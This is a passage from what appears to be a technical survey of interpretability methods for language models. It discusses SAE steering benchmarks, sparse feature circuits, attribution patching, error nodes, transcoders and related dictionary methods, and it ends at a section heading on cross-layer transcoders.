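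AxBench compared SAE steering with several alternatives. Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small added matrices. Difference-in-means adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. The table gives overall scores at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The two rows marked as a repeat come from Arad and colleagues, who reran the SAE part.

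| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeat, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeat, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the latent for each concept, taking the one whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Averaged over the four sites, this raised the area under the ROC curve for concept detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent can thus detect a concept very well and still be a poor way to produce it, which agrees with the split between input and output scores.

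Arad and colleagues describe their result as a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE scores. Much of that gain was present before selection, since their own run with all latents scored 0.293 and 0.387, well above the figures in *AxBench*. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. Within their run, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The average after selection also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the threshold, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its tokens worked better than both Arad and colleagues' output score and no selection in all three models tested.

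Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because of poor labels, since automatic labels often describe single words and miss broader themes. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with the latents whose activity best predicted it, kept the 50 best pairs, excluding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler.

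Dropping the output score from their selection made the results only modestly worse. This seems to conflict with the claim by Arad and colleagues that activating text has little value for finding latents to steer with. Topics of whole posts may differ from single words in this respect, since a latent for a topic can change a text without promoting the 20 tokens on its list. The *AxBench* score estimates what to expect from a latent with an automatic label, while both rebuttals report averages over selected latents, which show that good steering latents exist and that researchers can find them.

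Prompting remains a better tool than steering for controlling a model. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and see its value in research, where it can test whether a latent causes what its label describes. This test has a weakness, because steering holds a latent at a high value on every token, and the model may treat such a value differently from the smaller ones that occur in ordinary text.

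### Effects between latents

Steering connects one latent to the output and skips the steps in between. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for those steps. Their unit of measurement is the indirect effect, which compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the next token. For any internal quantity $a$, such as a latent's value,

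$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{clean} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{patch})) - m(x_{clean})$$

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the clean input, "The teacher", but sets the activation $a$ to its value from the patch input, "The teachers". If the model's preference for "are" rises, $a$ carries some of the information about grammatical number that the model uses to choose the verb.

An exact answer requires a separate run for every quantity. Marks and colleagues had 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for the token embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of its six layers. Together they have about 1,900 active latents at each token position, and each would need its own run on every pair of inputs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate:

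$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a_{clean}} \, (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

The gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$ on the clean input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the latents.

The estimate fails where the response to $a$ isn't close to linear. Let $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, with $a = 0$ on the clean input and $a = 3$ on the patch input. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values:

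$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{ig} = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \nabla_a m \big|_{t\, a_{clean} + (1-t)\, a_{patch}} \right) (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

With $N = 10$ and $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, the points are 3, 2.7 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and zero at the rest, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate at most sites but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, but the compute it needs grows with $N$ and with the depth of the model.

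### The circuit algorithm

Their algorithm turns these estimates into a graph.

1. Write every activation as $x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \epsilon$, where $b$ is the decoder bias and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This changes no numbers in the model. It makes each latent and each error a separate node of the computation, and Marks and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an error node.
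2. Run the model on the clean and patch inputs and store the value of every node.
3. Compute the gradient of $m$ with respect to every node and estimate the node's indirect effect. The error has to stay fixed in this step. Since $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, a gradient that let it vary would have each increase in a latent cancelled by an equal decrease in the error, and every latent would appear to have no effect.
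4. Average the effects over many pairs of inputs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in size.
5. Estimate the effect that passes along each edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, and keep the edges above a second threshold.
6. Label the remaining latents from the text that activates them and the tokens whose probabilities change when they are ablated.

The weight of an edge is the product of three factors: the change in $u$ between the two inputs, the rate at which $d$ changes with $u$, and the rate at which $m$ changes with $d$. For example, an edge has weight 3 if $u$ rises by 2, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 3 to $m$. Edges from one layer's residual stream to the next need a correction, because part of the influence goes through attention or the MLP and is already counted in separate edges. If 0.2 of the 0.5 goes through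 them, 0.3 remains for the direct edge and its weight falls to 1.8.

### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tried the method on English sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject.

| Structure | Start of the sentence | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
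| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

They measured how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains by its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average preference between the two verb forms, $m(C)$ is the preference with every node outside the circuit mean-ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the preference with all nodes mean-ablated. If these values are 4, 2.4 and 0, the circuit explains 60% of the behaviour. They counted nodes only from layer 2 onward, since the earliest latents mostly respond to particular words, which need not appear in the held-out sentences.

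On average over the four structures, fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE circuit explained most of the behaviour. Circuits built from neurons by the same procedure needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Ablating a few nodes from the SAE circuit destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to get the same effect.

This comparison is less one-sided than it looks, for two reasons. An SAE circuit can contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including the residual stream's coordinates, which are arbitrary and so can't be expected to allow a compact description. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

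They labelled a small circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause to see what it contained. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of a clause or phrase that modifies the subject, and the model uses these to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases overlaps heavily with this one, so the model seems to treat the two structures similarly. The labelled circuit is easy to read, but its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it covers about a fifth of the behaviour on this structure. This is far below the average for circuits of its size, 86 nodes.

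Marks and colleagues also ran the algorithm without hand-written tasks, on thousands of groups of text produced by a clustering method. Some groups mixed several mechanisms. In one group, the next token is always "to", but one latent promotes it after words that take an infinitive and another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition. They leave the evaluation of these automatically found circuits as an open problem.

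### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

One practical test of a circuit is whether someone can use it to change a model predictably. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Using a procedure they call SHIFT, they found the classifier's circuit, examined its 67 latents, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. One of these latents promotes language associated with women in biographies of women.

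The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The gender column is the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender, where 50 is chance, and the last column is its accuracy at predicting profession for the group, out of the four, where that accuracy was lowest.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
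| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT followed by retraining on the original, biased data performs almost as well as training on balanced data, even though the procedure never uses balanced data. The method in the neurons row used balanced data to choose which neurons to remove and still did much worse. The researchers also tried to choose neurons by interpreting them, but they could interpret almost none and gave up.

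This is good evidence that the labels are informative about causes, because an edit guided by them had the intended effect. However, this is a favourable case, because the classifier is simple and runs on a very small model, the cue is easy to recognise in text, and the people judging the latents had designed the test and knew which cue to expect.

### Error nodes

The SAEs in these experiments explain between 83% and 99% of the variance at their sites. Leaving out the rest would damage the model being studied. With an error node at every site, the latents and error sum to the original activation, so the measured effects are those of the original model. However, part of the circuit then consists of unlabeled vectors. Attribution graphs, a later method, include error nodes for the same reason.

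When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the model's performance on verb agreement fell severely, and no circuit could fully restore it, however many latents it had. Removing the error nodes of the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. The residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next, so all later layers lose whatever is removed from it, while removing an MLP's error node affects only what that MLP added.

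Error nodes pass the threshold and appear in the agreement circuits, so they contain information about the subject's number that the latents miss. If the errors were random noise of the same size, unrelated to whether the subject is singular or plural, swapping the error from "The teacher" for the one from "The teachers" would have no consistent effect on the verb, and the average over many pairs would be close to zero. The size of an error also does not predict how much it raises the model's prediction loss. The SAE for the residual stream at layer 3 explains 96% of the variance, compared with 92% at layer 0, but replacing the stream with the SAE's output raises the loss by 0.58 at layer 3 and by 0.24 at layer 0.

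Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give a direct test of what the reconstruction error contains. They use prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary", and measure the log probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". A sufficiency test replaces the activations of a group of attention heads with their reconstructions and checks whether the preference for "Mary" remains. A necessity test replaces them with the average activation plus the error. If the error contains nothing relevant, the preference should fall as far as it does with the average activation alone. For example, if the preference were normally 3.3, but 0 with the average activation alone and 1.1 with the error added, the error would restore a third of the preference.

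For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from known properties of the prompts. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that holds, minus the overall average. Reconstructions using separate directions for the recipient, the repeated name and the order of the names were both sufficient and necessary for the task, so these activations have a compact description in terms that people understand. Editing names through some SAEs trained only on prompts of this kind worked almost as well as editing them through the hand-built dictionary. However, researchers can build such a dictionary for comparison only if they know the relevant properties in advance.

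The latents matter even though the error nodes are important. In the agreement experiments, ablating a few latents removed the behaviour even when every error stayed in place, so the errors could not produce it alone. The errors may contain features too rare for the dictionary to include, or partial results that a later layer combines into something an SAE can represent, but we can't tell which from an error node alone.

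Dictionaries can miss a substantial part of a large model's activations. With its 2024 dictionary inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so a circuit without error nodes would at best describe this weaker model. Training dictionaries end to end reduces the loss they add when inserted into GPT-2 small, but the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B in 2026 still missed 15% of the variance. Neither result shows how much today's dictionaries would miss in a model of GPT-4's size.

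### Effects on one input and rules for all inputs

Even an exact measurement, with no error node involved, holds only for the inputs tested. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose patching shows that, on one text, a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP causes another latent to activate after it. This result doesn't show whether a latent for English surnames would have the same effect on another text, in which case the later latent has to do with surnames in general. It also doesn't show whether there are texts where the Polish surname latent is active but the later latent stays off because the MLP requires something else as well.

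The reason lies in the formula for the estimate. Let $z$ be the value of the earlier latent, $z'$ that of the later one, and $y$ the MLP's output. The effect of removing $z$ is roughly

$$z \, \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y} \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The latent's value $z$ varies from text to text, and the MLP's response to it, $\partial y / \partial z$, also varies because different texts activate different neurons. Exact patching avoids the linear approximation, but it still measures the latent's effect with only one set of neurons.

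Averaging an effect over many texts gives a single number but loses useful detail about how the effect varies between texts. In network A, the French input has an effect of 1 on legal texts and 0 on others, so if half of the texts are legal, the average is 0.5, which is correct for none of them. The agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues are also averages, over sentences that share a template. They describe how Pythia-70M handles those templates, but the model may process sentences with other structures differently.

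Interventions can still reveal differences that a dictionary can't. For example, setting the French input to 2 on a legal text would distinguish network A from network B, but the researcher has to think of trying that value. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that methods that measure effects through the original MLP give either a result for one input or an average that no longer describes any particular input. More experiments cover more cases, but a new text can still activate a set of neurons that none of them tested.

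## Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation

A transcoder avoids the problem of the MLP's changing set of active neurons by replacing the MLP. It is an MLP with one hidden layer, much wider than the original but with few units active at a time, trained to produce the original's output from the same input. Its hidden units are latents that people can try to label. Other researchers had already proposed the idea when Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and developed a way to trace circuits with them.

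### A different target

Let $x$ be the vector that enters an MLP. A transcoder for that MLP computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

These are the SAE's formulas with a new name for the output. The loss is what changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

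Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ therefore describes a pattern in the MLP's input, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ describes what goes into the residual stream when that pattern is present.

Network A computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ from a French signal and a law signal. A transcoder trained to predict $h$ from $(x_1, x_2)$ can match the network exactly with one latent, whose encoder row is $(1, 1)$ and whose bias is −1. These weights show that the latent adds the two signals and subtracts a threshold. However, network B gives the same outputs as network A on the four training inputs, so the same transcoder fits it equally well there, but at $(2, 1)$ the transcoder predicts 2 and network B outputs 1. A small error on the training text therefore doesn't prove that a transcoder computes its output the way the MLP does.

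### Links that hold across inputs

Suppose that transcoders replace the MLPs at two layers. Latent $i$ of the earlier one adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder column. The stream carries this sum forward to the later transcoder, and latent $j$ there takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder row $e_j$. Its pre-activation, the value before ReLU, is

$$a_j = b_j + \sum_i z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i) + e_j \cdot r$$

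where $b_j$ is the latent's bias and $r$ is everything else in the stream, such as the token's starting vector and the outputs of attention. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ is therefore $z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$. The first factor depends on the text. The second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text.

The link between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP had no such fixed factor, because it contained a sum over whichever neurons were active. In a transcoder, each nonlinearity belongs to a single latent and $z_i$ already includes its effect, so only additions and dot products lie between $z_i$ and $a_j$.

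Suppose two earlier latents have weights of 0.6 and −0.4 to a later latent with a bias of −0.2, and the rest of the stream contributes nothing.

| First latent | Second latent | Pre-activation of the later latent | Its activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.02 | 0 |

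The same two weights account for all four rows. The factorisation assumes the later latent is already active and leaves out its threshold, so a positive weight doesn't mean that the earlier latent can switch the later one on, as the last row shows. Shi and colleagues point out this limit. They also note that the fixed factor is a property of the transcoders, and that nobody has derived a bound on how far the transcoders' errors distort it. A smaller complication is that most models rescale the stream before each MLP by a factor that depends on the text. This factor multiplies all of a token's contributions equally, and circuit methods usually hold it at its value for the prompt.

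Researchers can use fixed weights to answer the question about Polish and English surnames that patching a single text leaves open. Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent at layer 6 of GPT-2 small whose strongest fixed links from layer 0 came from one latent for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones. From these links, they could conclude that the layer 6 latent responds to surnames in general, without having to read any text that activates it.

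They labelled the layer-0 latents in a similar way. Each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. The dot product of this embedding with a latent's encoder row measures how strongly the token directly activates the latent. They computed this for the whole vocabulary and called the result a de-embedding. For one layer-0 latent, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

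Most fixed weights are much less informative. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so nearly every pair of latents has some nonzero weight, including pairs that never occur in the same text. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, call these interference weights and say they make the raw weights between transcoder latents hard to interpret. Multiplying the weights by the activations helps because only a small fraction of the earlier latents are active on any given token, and the rest contribute zero.

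### Paths through an attention head

The same reasoning covers information that an attention head moves between positions, as long as the head's attention weights stay fixed. If latent $i$ is active at position $s$, and a head in a later layer gives that position the weight $A_{ts}$ when computing its output at position $t$, the contribution to latent $j$ at position $t$ is

$$A_{ts}\; z_i\; \left(e_j \cdot W_O W_V\, d_i\right)$$

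where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. With an activation of 2 and a fixed product of 0.5, the contribution is 0.8 when the attention weight is 0.8, and 0.1 when it is 0.1. The formula says how much the head passes on. The attention weight enters as a given number, although the model computed it from queries and keys that the same latents may have influenced.

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent on one text, compute how much each earlier latent and attention head contributes to its activation, and keep the largest contributors. They repeat this for each latent they kept until they reach the token embeddings, then merge the resulting paths into a graph.

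### Explaining latents without reading the text

A researcher who has seen the passages that activate a latent tends to look for a circuit that fits those passages. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran blind case studies on randomly chosen latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They could compute activations and circuits on real texts but could not look at the tokens in those texts, and they had to commit to an explanation before checking it.

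In one study, a transcoder latent received strong contributions from layer-0 latents at the current position, whose de-embeddings pointed to semicolons. Attention heads brought in contributions from latents at earlier positions: one for years such as 1973 and 1966, one for an opening bracket, and a layer-6 latent for surnames. The researchers guessed that the original latent responds to semicolons inside citations. They then checked the passages that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

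The rules gave the researchers more help than they may seem to, because many layer-0 latents respond to a single token and their de-embeddings nearly reveal the text. Six of the case studies barred the researchers from using the activations of layer-0 latents. Even so, a few detailed cases show that the method can work but give no reliable success rate. Dunefsky and colleagues say that more systematic tests would strengthen their results.

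### The greater-than circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to two-digit endings above 37. Earlier research found that the MLP at layer 10 is responsible for much of this behaviour and described that MLP neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a transcoder in place of the MLP, using all 100 prompts of this form.

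They picked the layer-10 latents whose activity varied most over the prompts and traced their inputs back through head 1 of layer 9. The strongest fixed links led to layer-0 latents with two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The layer-10 latents examined in detail raise the scores of years after those that activate them and lower the scores of earlier years. These results give a simple account of the computation, in which several latents each respond to a range of years and promote the years after it.

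To compare this with the neuron-level account, they kept only the $k$ most variable latents or neurons at layer 10, set the others to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level. Performance fell sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raises the score of every year about equally. They also report results without this latent, but identified it only after seeing the drop. The full transcoder doesn't match the original MLP on this task, so the latent-level account remains an approximation.

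### Interpretability scores and skip transcoders

Fixed links are useful only if people can understand the latents they connect. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 latents from a transcoder on Pythia-410M with 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs and judged them without knowing which method each came from. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. This difference is too small to rank the methods.

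Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a larger comparison using about 500 latents per dictionary, with Llama 3.1 70B as both labeller and judge. They also changed the transcoder's design. Once the set of active latents is fixed, a transcoder acts as a linear map whose rank is at most the number of active latents, for instance 32. An MLP with a given set of active neurons is also linear, but its rank is usually much higher. A skip transcoder adds a full matrix to make up for this:

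$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

If an MLP's output were $0.1x$, an ordinary transcoder would need a latent for every feature that $x$ might contain. A skip transcoder can set $W_{skip}$ to 0.1 times the identity matrix and use its latents for any nonlinear part of the computation.

The fuzzing scores in the table are the judge's accuracy, in per cent, at telling from a latent's description whether marked tokens activate it. The table also gives the percentage rise in prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. The SAEs reconstruct the MLP's output. TC means the ordinary transcoder, and a dash means the comparison did not include one.

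| Model | Active latents | Score: SAE | Score: TC | Score: skip | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: TC | Loss rise: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

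The skip transcoder scores better and raises the loss less in every row. Its labels are also more accurate on tokens where a latent is only weakly active, so the latents are more consistent than their top passages alone would show. Latents that each respond to a single token could produce such scores, as happened in the untrained networks that Heap and colleagues tested. The hand-judged sample from Pythia-410M gives some evidence against this explanation, since 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to one token regardless of context, but only 6 of the transcoder's did.

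Ordinary transcoders score almost as well on Pythia-160M, but they raise the loss more than SAEs do. They also raise it more with 64 active latents than with 32, although extra latents should help, which suggests imperfect or noisy training. The advantage in both measures at once therefore depends on the skip matrix, which nobody has interpreted and which Paulo and colleagues leave to later work. The matrix should at least preserve the fixed links between latents, because an earlier latent that reaches a later one through an intermediate layer's skip matrix contributes $z_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{skip}\,d_i)$, which is again an activation times a fixed number.

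### Whether transcoders match SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on MLP outputs in all three of their models. They trained several of each at different sparsity levels, inserted them into the model and compared how much the prediction loss rose at similar L0. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did in Gemma 2 2B, and Shi and colleagues describe transcoders as strictly worse at all six layers compared.

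Unequal tuning could explain much of this. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, which they acknowledge may have made the SAEs perform worse. According to Shi and colleagues, the Gemma Scope team lists the tuning of its training recipe as one possible reason for its own result. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders easily beat SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, though an ordinary transcoder might not have.

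Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, matched the two methods more closely, using FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images from text in several denoising steps and has separate MLPs for image and text positions. They trained SAEs and transcoders on both kinds of MLP at three depths, with the same architecture and training set-up. The only difference was that the SAEs received the MLP's output and the transcoders received its input. In all six cases, the transcoders' reconstruction error was comparable to or slightly lower than the SAEs' at the same L0. This is the best controlled of the comparisons, but it used an image-generation model and measured only reconstruction error, whereas the language-model comparisons measured loss.

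The two measures can favour different methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that earlier researchers preferred transcoders partly because, at a similar level of unexplained variance, transcoders disturb the model's predictions less than SAEs do. But on Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders disturbed the predictions more than SAEs did, so this pattern doesn't always hold.

In a test with known answers, a transcoder did better than an SAE, even though an SAE receives the very vector it has to produce. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 could be active on any token, and each neuron's output vector was a known target for a dictionary to recover. At layer 2, they trained an SAE and a transcoder with the same number of latents and the same number active,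 and matched each true vector with the closest decoder column. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that many sets of directions can reconstruct the outputs well, but fewer can also predict them from the inputs. Their test favours transcoders, because the MLP being imitated was already sparse and had the same form as a TopK transcoder. They reply that transcoders also did better with 4 or 16 active latents and with other sparsity rules, when the forms no longer matched exactly. But the MLP was sparse in all these runs, unlike an ordinary MLP. On the synthetic benchmark of Tang and colleagues, by contrast, transcoders recovered far fewer features than TopK SAEs.

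These results suggest that a well-trained transcoder can be almost as accurate as an SAE, in which case the fixed links between latents are a good reason to prefer it for tracing computations. The results don't support a general ranking by sparsity and error.

### When latents are too specific

Lindsey and colleagues argue that transcoders "shatter" a computation into too many pieces. Their transcoders represented addition with latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", which gives the last digit of the sum. A full table for last digits has up to 100 entries. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers in geometric patterns that let a simple transformation add them. If the ten digits lie on a circle, 36 degrees apart, then adding 9 to any digit is a rotation by 324 degrees. For example, it moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540 degrees,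 which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 lies.

A latent can't rotate anything, because it always writes in one fixed direction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replace the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The vector $e_t$, the threshold $b_t$ and the activation function $\phi$ determine when transform $t$ is on, much as an encoder row does for a latent. When it is on, it applies the matrix $U_t V_t$ to the stream, so its output depends on what the stream contains. In the example, a transform that switches on when the second number ends in 9 could apply the rotation to the first number. The matrices have limited rank to keep the number of parameters manageable. In the best version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ranks range from 32 to 512. Training penalises active transforms in proportion to the size of their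 matrices.

At the same number of parameters and the same L0, the mixtures reconstructed a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku with clearly lower error. The smallest mixture did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million latents. But L0 favors the mixtures in this comparison, because it counts a transform of rank 512 as one active unit, even though the transform has about as many parameters as 512 transcoder latents and can write in 512 dimensions. To understand the layer, a researcher has to understand the transform's whole matrix.

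The main difficulty with the method so far is determining what a transform does. The conditions that activate a transform are easier to label, about as easy as latents. One transform, for example, is active on Spanish text. But a transform has no output direction of its own, so Lindsey and colleagues use SAEs before and after the layer to see which latents it connects. Looking at the strongest connections in the weights alone didn't help much. Tracing single prompts worked better, but some transforms still seemed to add nothing, as when a "France" latent activated a "Paris" latent through a transform that was itself about France. The team presents the method as preliminary.

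### Predicting the next layer's latents

A transcoder is trained to predict a dense vector. Its loss doesn't reward latents that line up with latents in the next layer, and one latent's output may spread weakly over many of them. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains ordinary latents to have clear links to the next layer, whereas Lindsey and colleagues change what a unit can do.

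Their method has a dictionary for each layer. The dictionary for layer $t$ encodes $h^{(t)}$, the stream entering that layer, into a sparse vector $z^{(t)}$ and predicts $h^{(t+1)}$, the stream after it. Training has two phases.

1. Every dictionary except the last learns to predict the next layer's dense vector with 64 active latents. The last learns to reproduce the model's distribution over next tokens.
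2. Training starts again from the last layer and moves back towards the first, now with 32 active latents. At each layer, the encoder of the next layer turns the predicted stream into latents $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$, and the loss compares these with the latents of the real stream:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \|\hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\|^2$$

The next layer's dictionary stays frozen during this step, so training can't lower the loss by making the target easier.

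Kaneko and colleagues trained the method on eight models of up to 2 billion parameters. For each latent, they calculated what share of the total size of its fixed weights to the next layer's latents lay in the five largest. In GPT-2 small the share was 50%, compared with 27% for a transcoder and 21% for an SAE. The loss rewards this concentration, so they treat the figure as a check that training worked and use other tests to judge whether the latents are useful. Replacing the stream with the dictionary's prediction changed the output distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.048 across the models, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. In 15 of 16 tests on sentiment and truthfulness, steering with the new latents had the largest effect for the same change to the output distribution.

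In GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had clear successors from layer 14 to layer 17, and a latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution. Such a chain is a hypothesis about the model's computation. The link weights don't account for the limit of 32 active latents, so a strong weight may have no effect on a given text. Each dictionary also takes only one position as input at a time, although the real layer contains attention. When an attention head brings in new information from an earlier word, the dictionary has to predict it from what is already at the current position. And the second phase does not reward a feature that the next layer's latents don't represent, even if some later layer uses it.

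### Repeated latents and fixed attention

Several MLPs in a row may strengthen the same feature. Each transcoder imitates only one MLP, so each has to learn its own latent for that feature. Shi and colleagues note that dictionaries for separate layers can repeat one another in this way. If the MLPs at layers 4 to 9 all add to the direction for French legal text, a circuit contains six latents with nearly the same label and up to 15 direct links between them. A researcher has to follow this chain to find out that the model kept and amplified one feature. Cross-layer transcoders reduce the repetition by letting a latent write to the outputs of several MLPs.

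Transcoders also leave attention unexplained. Dunefsky and colleagues fix the attention weights at the values the model computes for each text. Mazur and colleagues do the same, and point out that the resulting circuits show where information moves but not why the model attends there. In the greater-than study, the transcoder explains what the layer-10 MLP does with the digits it receives from head 1 of layer 9, but not how that head comes to attend to the first year in the sentence.

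## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

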